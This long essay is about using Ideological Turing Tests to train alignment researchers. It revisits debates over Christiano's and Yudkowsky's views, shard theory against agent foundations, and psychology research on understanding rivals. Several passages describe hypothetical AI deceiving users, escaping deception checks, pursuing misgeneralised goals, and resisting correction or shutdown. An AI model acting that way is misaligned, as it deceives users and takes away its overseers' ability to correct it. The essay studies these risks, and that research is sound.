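A reader brought up computational complexity. NP is, roughly, the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proof that the answer is yes, even if finding the proof takes very long. Wentworth answered that most real-world problems are outside NP. For example, he couldn't write a program to check whether a refrigerator was the best one for his long-term values, because he didn't understand those values well enough. Another commenter accepted the example but thought it had little to do with complexity. In this commenter's view, the difficulty was that nobody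 had specified the problem precisely, and more computing power wouldn't fix that.

One commenter said they would be comfortable supervising a team of AIs trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and thought much of alignment might be similar. An engineer with 45 years of experience hoped so, but said their own designs hardly ever behaved as expected in the real world. The two could agree about mathematics and still disagree about alignment, where Wentworth worried that people would start from the wrong definitions.

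Another restatement in the same argument also failed. A commenter tried to describe how Mark and Wentworth differed about detecting deceptive AI. The commenter guessed that Mark would give more than a 30% chance, and Wentworth less than 5%, that being able to check for many kinds of deception would be enough to weed out every dangerously deceptive system. But Mark thought the chance was pretty low if developers had already committed themselves to building a powerful AI. He was more interested in using checks to learn how often training produces deception, so that developers could stop or change their methods. The commenter concluded that they and Mark agreed about the odds but disagreed about whether companies would stop. They took this as evidence that verification wasn't the main disagreement between Wentworth and Christiano either.

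### Judging the restatement without Christiano

Christiano didn't reply in the thread. One commenter suggested that he had withdrawn from public discussion because of his work for the US government, and warned that his published writing was well behind his current beliefs. Of the people in the thread, Mark and Shah came closest to holding Christiano's view, and they agreed that Wentworth's description was wrong. But they couldn't speak for Christiano, so this case is weaker evidence than Yudkowsky's correction of his own delta.

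The person who picked the post for LessWrong's readers first thought the description was fairly accurate and praised its simplicity. After hearing the objections, they thought they might have made a mistake. They still gave at least a 35% chance that, if people understood Christiano much better in five years, the post would look like a good rough guide to where he differs from many others.

Wentworth's near-zero credence deserves more suspicion than it got. A trainee who restates a rival's belief and finds almost no merit in it may have found a serious mistake, but is at least as likely to have misstated the belief. The claim that checking work is usually easier than producing it is much harder to dismiss than the claim that checking is generally easy. When a reader objected that Wentworth had given far too little evidence for such a strong verdict, he replied that the post wasn't meant to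 convince people of it.

Writing the two posts didn't change Wentworth's views much. When asked, he said he had known about both deltas for at least a couple of years and was mostly explaining them to others. But a reviewer of both posts, commenting under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, reported understanding Christiano and Wentworth better, "to the extent John summarized Paul well, but it feels right". Mark and Shah had rejected that summary of Christiano. The reviewer also liked deltas because they seemed less demanding than an ITT, which the reviewer thought asks people to put aside too much of what they think.

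Readers could have made some of the holders' corrections themselves. A close reader of the 2021 transcript might have noticed that a "plausible miracle" isn't very plausible, and a careful reader of Christiano could have distinguished "easier than generation" from "easy". Readers were much less likely to guess that Ngo expected people to carry out destructive plans, or that Yudkowsky would separate electrons from "easy to understand". The last two corrections depended on what the holders would say about cases the original texts hadn't settled, and trainees need to be able to answer the same sort of question from their restatements.

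### Exchanges since 2025

Wentworth replied to Yudkowsky's point about reflective concepts a year and a half later, when someone asked him to for LessWrong's review of posts from 2024. He wrote that of course an AI wouldn't use "easy to understand" internally as a human does. He had at first been puzzled about why Yudkowsky thought this was relevant, and guessed that Yudkowsky was used to beginners who imagine AI as human. But Wentworth thought an AI might still need the human version of such a concept to predict what people will do, even if it used the concept very differently from us. The two therefore seem to agree about how an AI thinks about its own effort, but it remains open whether the AI would form a usable concept of ours.

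Shah has had to correct descriptions of his own position too. In *rohinmshah's Shortform*, he disputed an account of how Google DeepMind intends to use AI for alignment research. He compared using AI for this to hiring people, including people more competent than himself, and wrote that it would be very misleading to say that his safety plan is "to hire people and have them do the work". One of the risks he listed was hiring somebody whose work looks good only because he is bad at evaluating it, and he thought the risks were more severe with AI. Shah's own view thus includes a worry very close to Wentworth's about verification.

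The natural abstraction dispute has moved on to moral concepts. In *Dialogue* (2026), David Dalrymple and a partner discussed whether there is a natural abstraction of Good. They began by stating their positions and asking what each expected the other to have missed, then tried to make their disagreements more precise without having to resolve them. Dalrymple argued that language models had learned such an abstraction between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, although they don't act on it reliably and often try to deceive users. From 2016 to 2023, he had thought that an AI could become a brilliant strategist without comparable moral understanding. He still thinks that is possible, but now believes that in practice the most efficient way to learn strategy involves learning nearly all human concepts, which makes alignment much easier than he had expected.

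If he is right, an AI can learn even the kind of concept that Yudkowsky thought it was least likely to share. Dalrymple's partner denied that humans or language models had discovered any such abstraction, and said models give contradictory moral answers depending on how people ask.

Dalrymple said he had regained confidence in the idea over the past year by talking to language models about it. His partner worried that long conversations with a model train a person's judgement on something that isn't a reliable source of truth. Anyone restating Dalrymple's current view would have to make those conversations sound like good evidence, and he acknowledged that he would have found them very suspicious in 2024.

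## Can agent foundations and shard theory state each other's case?

In an interview about shard theory, Filan (2023) asked Quintin Pope whether superhuman AI will look like "ruthless coherent utility optimization" or more like a jumble of desires that different situations bring out. Shard theorists and their critics both expect training to produce a jumble at first, and both expect a capable AI to become more coherent. They disagree about what the AI will want once it has done so. A trainee who assigned the ruthless optimiser to agent foundations and the jumble to shard theory would therefore misstate both views.

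### Why a capable AI might coherently pursue the wrong goal

The best-known agent foundations argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, though not everyone in the field shares their pessimism. In Shah's summary of Yudkowsky, the argument starts from the premise that an AI has to plan ahead to solve hard problems.

If the AI's choices conflict, it will waste resources. Suppose it would pay a dollar to swap silver for gold, a dollar to swap gold for diamond and a dollar to swap diamond for silver. After three trades it has its silver back and is three dollars poorer. An AI clever enough to notice this has a reason to rank the three consistently. If it also treats risks consistently, it will act as if it were choosing the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

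EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

P(o | a) is the chance that action *a* leads to outcome *o*, U(o) is how much the AI values that outcome, and the sum covers all possible outcomes. The trading example doesn't prove that every capable mind works like this, since an AI could avoid the loss by refusing the last trade. It also puts no limits on U, so an AI could have consistent preferences whether it valued diamonds, paperclips or human happiness.

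The worry is that people can't choose U precisely. Training favours certain behaviour, and many goals can produce the same behaviour in training. Suppose an AI values a diamond at 1 and a glass imitation at 0.2 (the numbers are invented). Whenever its trainers offer it one of each, it takes the diamond. Later it controls 1,000 units of energy, and a diamond takes 10 units to make while an imitation takes 1. It could make 100 diamonds, worth 100 to it, or 1,000 imitations, worth 200, so it makes only imitations, even though it passed every test. It also has a reason to stop people from correcting it, because a corrected AI would make fewer imitations.

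This argument doesn't require the AI to want reward. In his 2022 list of dangers, Yudkowsky argued that an AI trained very hard on an exact objective may still not pursue it in new circumstances. He pointed out that evolution selected humans for spreading their genes, but humans don't set out to do that.

### How reward produces shards

Shard theorists also deny that an AI must want what its trainers reward, but they try to explain what it will want by following the learning process step by step. Turner and Pope describe a baby who likes juice. When the baby happens to grab and drink some, the sweet taste strengthens the habit of grabbing juice it can see. Later, when the baby has a rough idea of the room, it turns round by chance and sees juice. The reward now also strengthens turning round when there is juice behind it. Over many such episodes, simple reflexes become attached to the baby's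 model of the world and then to its plans. The baby ends up wanting juice, a thing in the world, rather than the reward signal in its brain.

Other rewards build other shards, such as one for playing with toys and one for being near adults. When several shards are active, each influences the choice of plan, and shard theorists describe this as bidding.

The mathematics of a simple form of reinforcement learning shows why reward need not become the goal. After the system takes action *a* in situation *s*, training changes the network's adjustable numbers, θ, by

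Δθ = α × R × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability the network gave to that action, ∇ marks the direction of change that would make the action more likely, R is the reward and α sets the size of the step. The reward determines how much training strengthens an action the system took. A much larger reward for an action it never tried has no effect. Turner's example is an AI that could earn a million points in the game StarCraft by performing 300 precise actions that trigger a glitch. If it never happens to perform that sequence, training can't teach it to seek the glitch.

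By the time an AI understands reward, it may also have other values it wants to protect. Steven Byrnes, who has a related theory of the brain, compared this to avoiding cocaine. He has never taken it because he knows it would make him want more.

Turner once gave about a 60% chance that AI agents would care about reward at least somewhat, and a 2–5% chance that they would decide mainly on the basis of reward or something very close to it. A trainee who writes "shard theorists say AI won't want reward" has overstated the view.

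Lawrence Chan, who published a summary of shard theory in December 2022, thought it underestimated the danger of an AI coming to aim at reward directly. As people train an AI on more kinds of tasks, fewer stand-in goals will match reward on all of them, so training should increasingly favour an AI that aims at reward itself. Turner answered that something can be advantageous even if no path leads to it, and compared the argument to a gunsmith who works out that wolves with sniper rifles would do very well and concludes that evolution will provide the rifles. The warning is fair, but the analogy exaggerates the gap, because an AI that already has a concept of reward is much closer to wanting it than wolves are to evolving rifles.

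### The argument about diamonds

Diamonds were an agent foundations test case before Turner used them. *Diamond maximizer*, a page on Arbital, a reference site that covers alignment problems, poses the problem of writing a program that would make as much diamond as possible if it ran on an impossibly large computer. Because physics makes it fairly clear what counts as diamond and the computer has enough processing power, the remaining problem is how to direct a mind at a goal.

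Turner set himself a different task in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022). He wanted an AI that makes lots of diamonds, even if it also wants other things, and he imagined training it with ordinary methods. The AI first learns about the world, including what a diamond is, from a huge amount of data, and learns to move around by imitating people. Then its trainers reward it for approaching a diamond and penalise it for approaching a sapphire, five chairs or a shiny white object that isn't a diamond. Turner expects this to connect the AI's concept of a diamond to its decisions. The tasks get harder, with chess games and mazes, but each ends with a diamond, so the diamond shard keeps growing. Weaker shards form for games, power and human approval.

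Eventually the AI understands its own training and acts to preserve its values. It also notices that it sometimes stops to look at a nearby diamond and misses a chance to collect 100 others. If it collected them first and looked afterwards, it would satisfy both wants. For reasons like this, its shards agree on one consistent set of goals, in what Turner calls a "values handshake". The result is a stable utility function. Turner thus reaches the coherent agent that Yudkowsky and Soares worry about, by a similar argument about waste. (His AI also kills everyone. He accepts this because the exercise is about whether people can choose an AI's goal, not whether the goal is a good one.)

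Soares responded in October 2022 with *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*. He argued that an AI trained around diamonds would never learn to think, and that tasks that required real thought would give it goals unrelated to diamonds, such as understanding the world. Turner replied that his plan already included demanding tasks, and that he didn't mind if the AI also valued understanding.

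Soares also expected the AI to pick up goals such as glittering things, or being near diamonds, rather than the existence of diamonds. Turner agreed that this was one of the main ways his story could fail, but asked why the AI would form these goals "rather than" a diamond goal, and not "in addition to" one. The answer affects whether the AI makes any diamonds. In the example with the imitations, it made none because it treated glass as a poor but acceptable substitute. If it wanted diamonds and glass separately, and cared less about each extra piece of either, it would make some of both. Turner similarly argued that an AI that wants both diamonds and staples could use one kind of comet for diamonds and another for staples.

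Soares's strongest objection concerned reflection. People may strongly enjoy mocking a rival group and also feel slightly uneasy about it, and nobody can tell from the strength of these feelings which will win when they think it over. An AI's shards might resolve their conflicts just as unpredictably. Turner answered that the AI would judge any new set of goals by its current values, so it would reject a set that led to fewer diamonds. But he assumed that the diamond shard would mostly be in control by then, which is part of what Soares doubted. Turner conceded that reflection seemed sensitive to details and needed much more serious work, perhaps a mathematical theory of how values form coalitions.

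Another critic saw a fatal flaw in the assumption that the trainers would label every example correctly. If they made mistakes, the AI might learn to predict the labels instead of recognising diamonds. The critic quoted Turner as writing that the presence of a diamond would "perfectly classify" the cases. The post now has "strongly distinguish", so Turner seems to have softened the claim. In a footnote, he says that occasional mistakes would only somewhat weaken the diamond shard.

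### Did they accept each other's restatements?

Soares described Turner's plan as training the AI around diamonds, shaping its rewards and hoping that "at least some care-about-diamonds makes it across the gap". Turner took this to imply that his proposal wasn't new or impressive. He replied that he wasn't proposing an impressive technique, because he was arguing that people might not need one. Soares also wrote that Turner had said almost nothing in his section on reflection about how the AI would resolve its conflicts, but Turner pointed out that he had discussed this in the next two sections. Turner would probably have caught the omission if Soares had asked him to check the summary before publication.

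Soares ended by saying that the original problem was to build an AI that *definitely* optimises for one simple thing, because solving it would teach people how to direct minds in general. Turner hadn't claimed to solve that problem, and thought MIRI should never have chosen it. In December he added a note to his post saying that the story was not an attempt to get a diamond maximiser. Soares can still argue that Turner's version is less useful, but he can't argue that Turner attempted the original problem and failed.

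Turner also restated Soares's view. He understood Soares to predict that an AI with a strong diamond shard would adopt a goal that produced no diamonds, and asked why it would do that. Soares doesn't seem to have answered. He might have objected to the word "strong", since he thought the AI would be lucky to have a diamond shard at all.

A critic commenting on Turner's post did better, writing that Turner's story depended mainly on path dependence, meaning that what an AI learns early affects what it comes to want later. In shard terms, training has to develop the shards that already work instead of strengthening every shard that might have helped. The critic doubted that this would hold in very large networks, and found it suspiciously convenient that the quirks of real training should be exactly what alignment needs.

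Turner thanked the critic and replied to one objection, noting that the critic seemed to have already guessed his reply. He didn't find the convenience suspicious, because a learning process that gives some people good values might do the same for AI. Turner never said he would have put his view in the critic's words, but correctly predicting the answer a view's holder would give is a large part of passing an ITT.

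### Chan's summary and the problem inside the head

Chan wasn't part of the shard theory group and warned that he was probably misrepresenting it in places. He talked to Turner several times before publishing and reduced the theory to nine claims, including that shards care about things in the AI's model of the world, that the order of training strongly affects values, and that the more goal-directed shards will eventually take control.

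In the comments, Turner disputed Chan's argument about reward but not his account of shard theory. The corrections came from people whose views Chan had used for comparison. Byrnes said Chan had muddled part of Byrnes's theory, and the proponent of a model in which the mind consists of "subagents" said that some of its parts act out of habit, much like shards. Chan added a link to Byrnes's correction and apologised to the other writer for not reading the relevant posts. He had consulted proponents of shard theory, but apparently not of the views he compared it with.

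Two months after rejecting shard theory, Soares offered Chan $3,000 for the summary and asked for an even shorter version of each claim. The offer was a generous way to encourage a clear statement of the theory.

In 2024, Richard Ngo complained on his personal thread on LessWrong that shard theory was neither a theory nor a hypothesis. He thought it mostly renamed the common assumption that neural networks are sets of heuristics, or rules of thumb, and ignored the most interesting question, how such a set turns into a rational agent. Turner replied that people usually use "heuristics" to mean a collection of shallow statistical tricks, while he meant heuristics that interlock and feed into one another until they make up intelligence.

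Another researcher in the thread liked shard theory better than Ngo did but saw the same gap in it. In shard theory, an AI starts with simple rules, such as going to a diamond when one is nearby, and ends with shards that have beliefs and negotiate with each other. The researcher thought the theory didn't explain how the rules develop into such shards, and so reproduced "inside the head" a problem the field already had with whole AI systems.

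Turner agreed that there was "a substantial gap". He said he had been working on a description of how shards might plan, but burned out before getting past the basics. People kept telling him that everyone already knew his ideas, but he didn't think they understood them. He turned to experiments, and believed he had found several situation-dependent shards in a small network trained to solve mazes. A fair statement of shard theory should admit the gap, since Turner, the theory's co-founder, admits it himself.

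### Pope and Yudkowsky

In 2023, Pope published a long reply to a podcast in which Yudkowsky argued that AI was almost certain to end humanity. Pope put the chance at around 5%. His most important objection was to the analogy between evolution and AI training. Evolution could change only the genome, which sets up the brain's learning process and reward circuits, so it couldn't adjust anyone's values directly. Our ancestors also had no concept of genetic fitness for it to attach rewards to. Training, by contrast, acts directly on the network that holds the AI's values, and the AI will probably have a concept of what people want before training ends. Pope concluded that we can learn almost nothing about AI from evolution's failure to make people care about their genes.

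Yudkowsky commented that the reply was long and asked for its strongest point. Pope chose a passage about whether current AI improves itself. He had taken Yudkowsky to mean that models don't get better at learning as training goes on, and had cited evidence that they do. Yudkowsky answered that Pope had completely misunderstood him, and that he had meant GPT-4 doesn't get smarter each time somebody runs it. Pope admitted that this reading had never occurred to him, because comparing a person's lifelong learning with a single run of a finished model made no sense in his own framing. He added the correction to his post and argued there that the corrected claim was also wrong, since researchers can already build systems that keep learning while they act.

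So the passage Pope was surest about rested on a misreading, even though he had read a great deal of Yudkowsky's work. Yudkowsky also complained that Pope had responded to an unscripted podcast for beginners instead of his written arguments. Pope replied that he had answered one of those in an earlier post, which had received less than a twentieth as many comments. Yudkowsky didn't address the argument about evolution in that exchange, although Pope had said he most wanted an answer to it.

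Readers thought Pope had misread other passages. Yudkowsky had used ice cream to show how values go astray in a new environment. Pope explained that people come to want ice cream because they eat it and it activates their reward circuits, and concluded that trainers shouldn't reward an AI for bad actions. One reader asked whether this just meant using the true reward function. In that reader's view, Yudkowsky's point was that examples from our ancestors' world couldn't distinguish a taste for nourishing food from a taste for ice cream, because ice cream didn't exist yet. Another reader added that an AI might find its own equivalent of ice cream after training, when nobody is there to withhold the reward. Pope explained well how the craving starts, but Yudkowsky was worried about cravings that trainers don't foresee.

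### The exercise in both directions

The passages below are inventions. So are the marks, although they rely on what holders have written. Suppose first that a trainee in agent foundations has to state the case for shard theory. A failing answer might read:

> Shard theorists think a neural network is just a bag of heuristics. It has no real goals, so they aren't worried about a powerful AI pursuing the wrong one. If we reward it often enough for behaving well, it will pick up a mixture of habits, and they hope some of the nice ones will survive when it becomes intelligent. They find this plausible because humans are a mixture of habits too, and most of us turn out all right.

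A shard theorist might accept the interest in human beings but would reject most of the rest. Turner has objected to the comparison with a bag of heuristics, because the AI in his story has goals and kills everyone to achieve them. He has also denied that his plan is a vague hope, since he gives reasons for each step.

> Shard theory gives a richer picture of how AI systems learn. On this view, a trained system may have several values, which may depend on context, and reward can shape them in complicated ways. We should therefore study training carefully and not assume that a system will have exactly the values its designers intended. Human development may be a useful source of ideas, although AI differs from people in important ways.

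Neither the holder nor Soares would find much to correct here, but a helpful holder would ask for the reasoning behind almost every sentence. The trainee hasn't said why an AI would come to want diamonds and not reward, or what would happen if trainers changed the order of its tasks.

> Reward strengthens whatever thinking came before it. If an AI earns reward by recognising diamonds and walking up to them, its concept of a diamond gains influence over its decisions. By the time it understands reward, it already cares about diamonds, and it will reject plans that would make it care less. So what it learns first matters a great deal. I can't yet explain how simple influences grow into careful planning. If the order of training made no difference, I'd give up this account.

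A shard theorist would probably accept this, perhaps after adding that the AI will care about other things too and that trainers have to make sure it learns "diamond" and not "gem". Its last sentence states a crux, but the trainee got it from the critic who wrote about path dependence. A shard theorist might say they would revise the story before giving it up.

Now suppose that a shard theory trainee has to state the agent foundations case as Yudkowsky and Soares make it:

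> Agent foundations researchers think a powerful AI will be a perfectly rational machine whose one goal is to get as much reward as possible. Nobody can write a perfect reward function, so the AI will find a loophole and destroy us. They got this idea from imaginary computers with unlimited power and from evolution, which failed to make people care about their genes. Neither has much to do with how anyone trains a neural network.

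The trainee's worst mistake is about reward. Yudkowsky expects an AI *not* to pursue the exact objective its trainers used, so the trainee has attributed to the rival school a belief that both schools reject. The unlimited computer is a deliberate simplification, not evidence about real networks. The last sentence is Pope's objection to the view, so it doesn't belong in a statement of that view.

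> Agent foundations researchers raise important questions about goals and agency. They warn that an advanced AI might not do what its designers intended, and that small mistakes could have serious consequences. They bring welcome mathematical care to a field that often relies on trial and error. Some of their models are idealised, but simple models can be illuminating. Researchers of every school would benefit from thinking harder about what they want AI to do before they build it.

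Soares might ask which small mistakes the trainee had in mind, and why they would be serious. The compliments make the lack of an argument harder to notice.

> Many different goals would make an AI behave well in training, and we can't tell which ones it has learned. To solve new problems it must plan, and it can plan equally well for any goal. Once it can examine itself, it will settle the conflicts between its drives in some way we didn't choose. I see no reason to expect diamonds at the end, or anything else we'd value, and by then it won't let us correct it. I'd worry less if you could show me which drives survive and why.

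Soares would recognise the point about conflicting drives as his own. He might not accept the last sentence, and the trainee can find out only by asking him. He wants to know how to aim a mind in general, so an account of which drives survive in one kind of AI might not reassure him much.

### One follow-up question for each

A mentor could ask the trainee who restated shard theory what happens when the AI reflects on its own shards. Someone who wrote the failing answer could say only that the habits carry on, and the polite answer doesn't favour any particular reply. The strong answer implies that the AI will judge possible changes by its present values and reject those that lead to fewer diamonds. To give Turner's full answer, the trainee would have to add that the shards bargain with each other until they agree on consistent goals. When someone asked whether such an AI would end up maximising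 expected utility, Turner said that many would, but thought this a fairly mild claim because the AI would be making a utility function to serve the values it already had.

Other readers who used the shard framework gave different answers in the comments under *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*. One thought that shards for seeking power or doing science would win, because they are closest to the machinery that does the reflecting. Those shards might plan around the others, as a person plans around an urge to eat ice cream. Another reader suggested treating reflection as one more training situation and rewarding the AI for concluding that it wants more diamonds. A mentor therefore shouldn't mark a trainee down just for disagreeing with Turner.

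The trainee who restated agent foundations could be asked a question that a critic of Soares raised in the same comments. People have become far more capable than their ancestors, and most still want children, so why expect a capable AI to abandon what its training favoured? A commenter replied that people with more education and income tend to have fewer children, often because they can now satisfy other drives instead, with contraception, pets or spending on themselves. If every generation has too few children to replace itself, the number of descendants eventually falls towards zero. The critic answered that MIRI predicts more than a partial loss, with an over 99% chance that an AI won't care about people *at all*, even if its makers trained it to.

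A trainee who wrote the failing answer has mentioned evolution but can't explain why people still have children. The strong answer helps more, since new abilities let people settle old conflicts in ways evolution didn't favour. But the trainee also wrote that nothing we value would be left, and now has to explain why an AI would keep nothing when people have kept something. The cheap imitations provide one possible reason. (Pope would reject the question, because evolution never trained anyone's values directly.)

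### What a fair statement needs now

Recent agent foundations work, such as Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical paper of April 2026 and Alex Altair's 2025 defence of working without experiments, concerns how to build the theory, so it gives a trainee little reason to rewrite the argument about goals. A bigger change is that language models can now accurately describe much of what people value. But Soares's 2022 objection didn't depend on the AI failing to understand what a diamond is. Unless a trainee says clearly that the worry is about what an AI will pursue, a holder of the opposing view will answer it by pointing to this ability of language models.

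The main change for shard theory is that leading models now reason in words before they act. In 2022, Turner thought AGI was more likely to come from language models and written reasoning than from the kind of training in his story. He chose that training because he was more comfortable thinking about it. The AI in his story learns to reflect fairly late, after its diamond shard has become strong, whereas a language model can discuss its own values as soon as it has learned to write about values. A trainee restating shard theory today should therefore say which shards would be strong by that point, and why.

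A commenter on *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, writing after OpenAI announced its o3 reasoning model in December 2024, was optimistic because they thought that human values had turned out to be simpler than Yudkowsky expected, and that an AI's training data determines its values much more than the learning algorithm does. Another reader replied that people may not need an AI to share their values fully, as long as it does what they intend. None of these arguments depends on shards, but a trainee could easily attribute them to shard theorists, who are also hopeful about training.

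*What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* discusses the newer systems. One participant called shard theory incomplete but not wrong, and thought that people's uses of it had probably caused more mistakes than progress so far. They had long criticised the theory because they thought a more goal-directed shard would eventually take control, but then found the same claim on Chan's list of what shard theorists believe and wondered whether it was a criticism at all.

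## What does a trainee learn from the exercise?

Mentors who set an ITT hope trainees will learn what a rival school believes sooner than shard theory's long-time critic did. They might also hope that a trainee learns to predict what a rival would say about a new case, notices assumptions picked up from a mentor, finds the crux of a disagreement and chooses better research questions. Nobody appears to have tested any of this on alignment trainees, so the evidence has to come from experiments with couples, students and small groups making decisions.

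### Predicting what a rival would say

In 25 experiments reported in *Perspective Mistaking* (2018), Eyal, Steffel and Epley found that putting yourself in other people's place slightly reduced how accurately you understood them, by 0.23 standard deviations on average. They also described some tests of understanding to 336 people, and about 68% expected this kind of perspective-taking to improve the results.

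That average includes tests such as telling fake smiles from real ones, which have little to do with alignment. When people predicted somebody's preferences or opinions, perspective-taking made almost no difference to how many they got right. In one experiment, it raised people's average score at predicting their partners' opinions from 4.89 out of 21 to 6.00. But when the researchers repeated the task, the average fell from 4.64 to 4.03. So imagining a rival's view is more likely to be useless to a trainee than harmful.

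The last experiment compared imagining a partner's perspective with asking about it. One member of each of 104 couples predicted how strongly the other would agree with 20 statements. Some predictors first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were the partner. Others spent the five minutes asking their partner about all or half of the statements. The partners answered in ordinary words, so the predictors still had to work out which point on a seven-point scale their partner would choose.

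| What the predictor did first | Correct predictions out of 20 | Predictor's own estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy | 4.90 | 12.60 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 3.95 | 13.48 |
| Asked about half the statements (two groups) | 7.43 and 6.35 | 14.45 and 13.53 |
| Asked about all the statements | 8.60 | 14.80 |

Random guessing would get about three right. The drop from 4.90 to 3.95 could be chance, but the people who imagined their partner's day also made predictions that were further from the partner's answers on average, and that difference was statistically significant. Those who asked about half the statements improved only on that half. Everyone was far too confident, and the people who had asked almost directly for the answers were not much more confident than the rest.

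Writing an ITT answer alone resembles the five minutes of imagining, while a holder check is closer to the five minutes of asking. This suggests most of what trainees learn about a rival's views comes from the holder. In Behavioral Scientist's *Be Mindwise*, Nicholas Epley warns that if you are wrong about the other side's perspective, considering it carefully will only magnify the consequences. A trainee who spends a week polishing an answer before showing it to anyone may only learn to state a misunderstanding more clearly.

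Asking may help more in alignment than it did with the couples. Eyal and colleagues used unrelated statements, so a partner's answer to one was no guide to the next. But the views of a research school are connected. If a prosaic researcher tells you they expect dangerous failures to appear first in weak models, you can guess what they think about testing, releasing models gradually and how urgently we need a theory of agency. Wentworth made this kind of guess when he derived many of Christiano's conclusions from one belief about verification, but people close to Christiano's views said he had the belief wrong.

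A mentor could borrow the design with half the statements to measure how far a trainee's understanding carries over to cases they haven't discussed. The mentor writes twelve new cases, such as a model that behaves well in every test but gives inconsistent reasons for it, and the holder writes down an answer to each. The trainee predicts the holder's answers to six of the cases, discusses the other six with the holder, and then predicts the first six again. If the second predictions are no more accurate than the first, the discussion taught the trainee little that carries over. The mentor can score the predictions against the holder's answers even though nobody knows which school is right about AI.

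### Noticing inherited assumptions

Telling people to be fair does little to reduce their bias. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, tested a more specific instruction, to consider possibilities that conflicted with one's current beliefs. They ran two experiments, with 150 participants in all, on how people judge new evidence about social issues and how they test their impressions of someone's personality. In both, considering the opposite reduced bias more than an instruction to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

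A trainee could use this technique when reading the other school's work. Suppose someone in agent foundations reads that a safety method worked on a small model but failed on a larger one, and takes this as proof that experiments on small models are a waste of time. They could ask whether they would have changed their mind if the method had worked on both. If they would have dismissed that result as irrelevant to very powerful AI, they have found an assumption of theirs that this kind of experiment can't test.

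But people can become less biased without noticing any assumption. According to *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, people who think of an opposing possibility may split the difference between the two, or may feel less certain and choose an answer near the middle. A trainee whose confidence that humanity gets only one chance falls from 90% to 70% may have realised that the belief depends on AI improving suddenly, or may just have moved towards the middle. The same doubt applies to the shift in people's positions that Gamba and colleagues measured. A mentor could ask the trainee to list the premises of their own school before and after the exercise. A new premise on the second list would be better evidence than a changed percentage that the trainee had noticed an assumption.

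Considering the opposite doesn't always work, either. In an experiment in *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, people rated a supplier after seeing a high figure that tended to raise their ratings. Those who considered the opposite gave lower ratings for cost, 5.75 compared with 6.21. Their ratings for service were only slightly lower, 5.09 compared with 5.30, and that difference could easily be chance.

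It is also unclear how long such improvements last. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) found only 12 studies that measured the effect of training against cognitive biases at least two weeks later. Only one also checked whether people behaved differently outside the training. Eleven of the 12 tested games or videos, and in most of them the games still had an effect after the delay. But Korteling and colleagues concluded there wasn't enough evidence that such training substantially improves real-life decisions.

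One of the biases in those studies was projection, the tendency to assume that other people think as you do. People who had played a game still showed less of it 12 weeks later, while the effect of watching a video had disappeared. This is encouraging for mentors who prefer exercises to lectures. But reducing projection may not be enough to help trainees understand other people's views. In Eyal and colleagues' experiments, including those with couples, people who relied less on their own point of view didn't reliably become more accurate about anyone else's.

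### Real opponents and pretend ones

A trainee who presents a rival school's case to their own research group is acting as a devil's advocate, and the social psychologist Charlan Nemeth has doubts about devil's advocates. In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), she describes an experiment in which people who all favoured a low award for an injured person discussed the amount by computer. The researchers scripted the messages that appeared to come from the rest of the group, so that some participants saw everybody agree with them and others saw one person argue for a high award. Some of those who saw the disagreement believed it was sincere, while others knew that the experimenter had asked the person to play devil's advocate.

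The arguments were identical in both cases, but people who thought the disagreement was sincere afterwards listed thoughts on both sides of the question, while people who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts in favour of their own position, as if they had been convincing themselves they were right. Nemeth suspects that people respond differently to someone who is playing a part because they know they can't change that person's mind.

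Another experiment, with 201 employees and managers in groups of three, found a similar difference. People tend to look for information that supports what their group already prefers. Real disagreement among members reduced this tendency more than appointing a devil's advocate did.

These experiments measured how the devil's advocate affected the audience, not what the advocate learned, so they are not evidence that writing an ITT answer fails to help the writer. But they are a reason not to make the trainee's answer the group's only exposure to a rival school. An agent foundations group that hears one of its own members make the prosaic case may leave more confident in its own view, so the mentor should also invite someone who holds the prosaic view.

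An open letter to the organisers of MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, led to a discussion in 2023 about inviting outsiders. Its writer suggested asking the philosophers Thomas Metzinger and Andy Clark to speak, and thought Clark might be able to identify the blind spots of young alignment researchers. The writer probably had the same blind spots, and so couldn't say what they were.

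A director of MATS was interested but worried about encouraging people to think of AGI as if it were human. The director preferred to picture it as an "alien god", which assumed less about how an AI thinks, though they admitted the picture was wrong. That preference is reasonable, but it made the director more hesitant to invite an outsider, who might have usefully questioned it.

### Finding the crux

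The teaching method that most resembles an ITT comes from David Johnson, Roger Johnson and Karl Smith at the University of Minnesota. Johnson, Johnson and Smith (2000), in *Constructive Controversy*, divide students into groups of four, and each group into two pairs. For a question such as whether civil disobedience is good for a democracy, the students go through five steps:

1. Each pair researches the position the teacher has assigned to it and prepares the best case it can.
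2. The pairs present their cases, and each takes notes on the other's.
3. They argue, attacking the other position and defending their own.
4. They swap sides, and each pair presents the best case for the position it has just attacked.
5. They stop arguing for either side and write a joint report that combines the best evidence from both.

Students then take an individual test on both positions. Johnson and colleagues combined the available studies and found that students who used this method outperformed those who debated by 0.40 standard deviations, those in groups that avoided disagreement and compromised quickly by 0.68, and those who studied alone by 0.87. If scores follow a bell curve, the first figure means that the average student who used the method did better than about 66% of those who debated. The researchers also report that students learned the opposing position more accurately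 than with the alternatives. Students were curious enough to read more library material, and more of them watched an optional film.

The inventors of the method collected this evidence themselves, and two of them wrote a later review, *Energizing Learning* (2009). The comparison with debate also can't show how much the swap in step four contributed. In the debates, a judge decided who had presented best, while the students in the controversies changed sides and then had to agree on a report. Any of these differences could explain the 0.40.

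The swap is the most useful part for a trainee, because the pair whose position is being presented can listen and object. But in the classroom version, the teacher assigned the positions, so the objectors had only learned theirs that week. Alignment trainees from different schools of thought could use their own views instead, and each pair would then check a restatement of something it believes.

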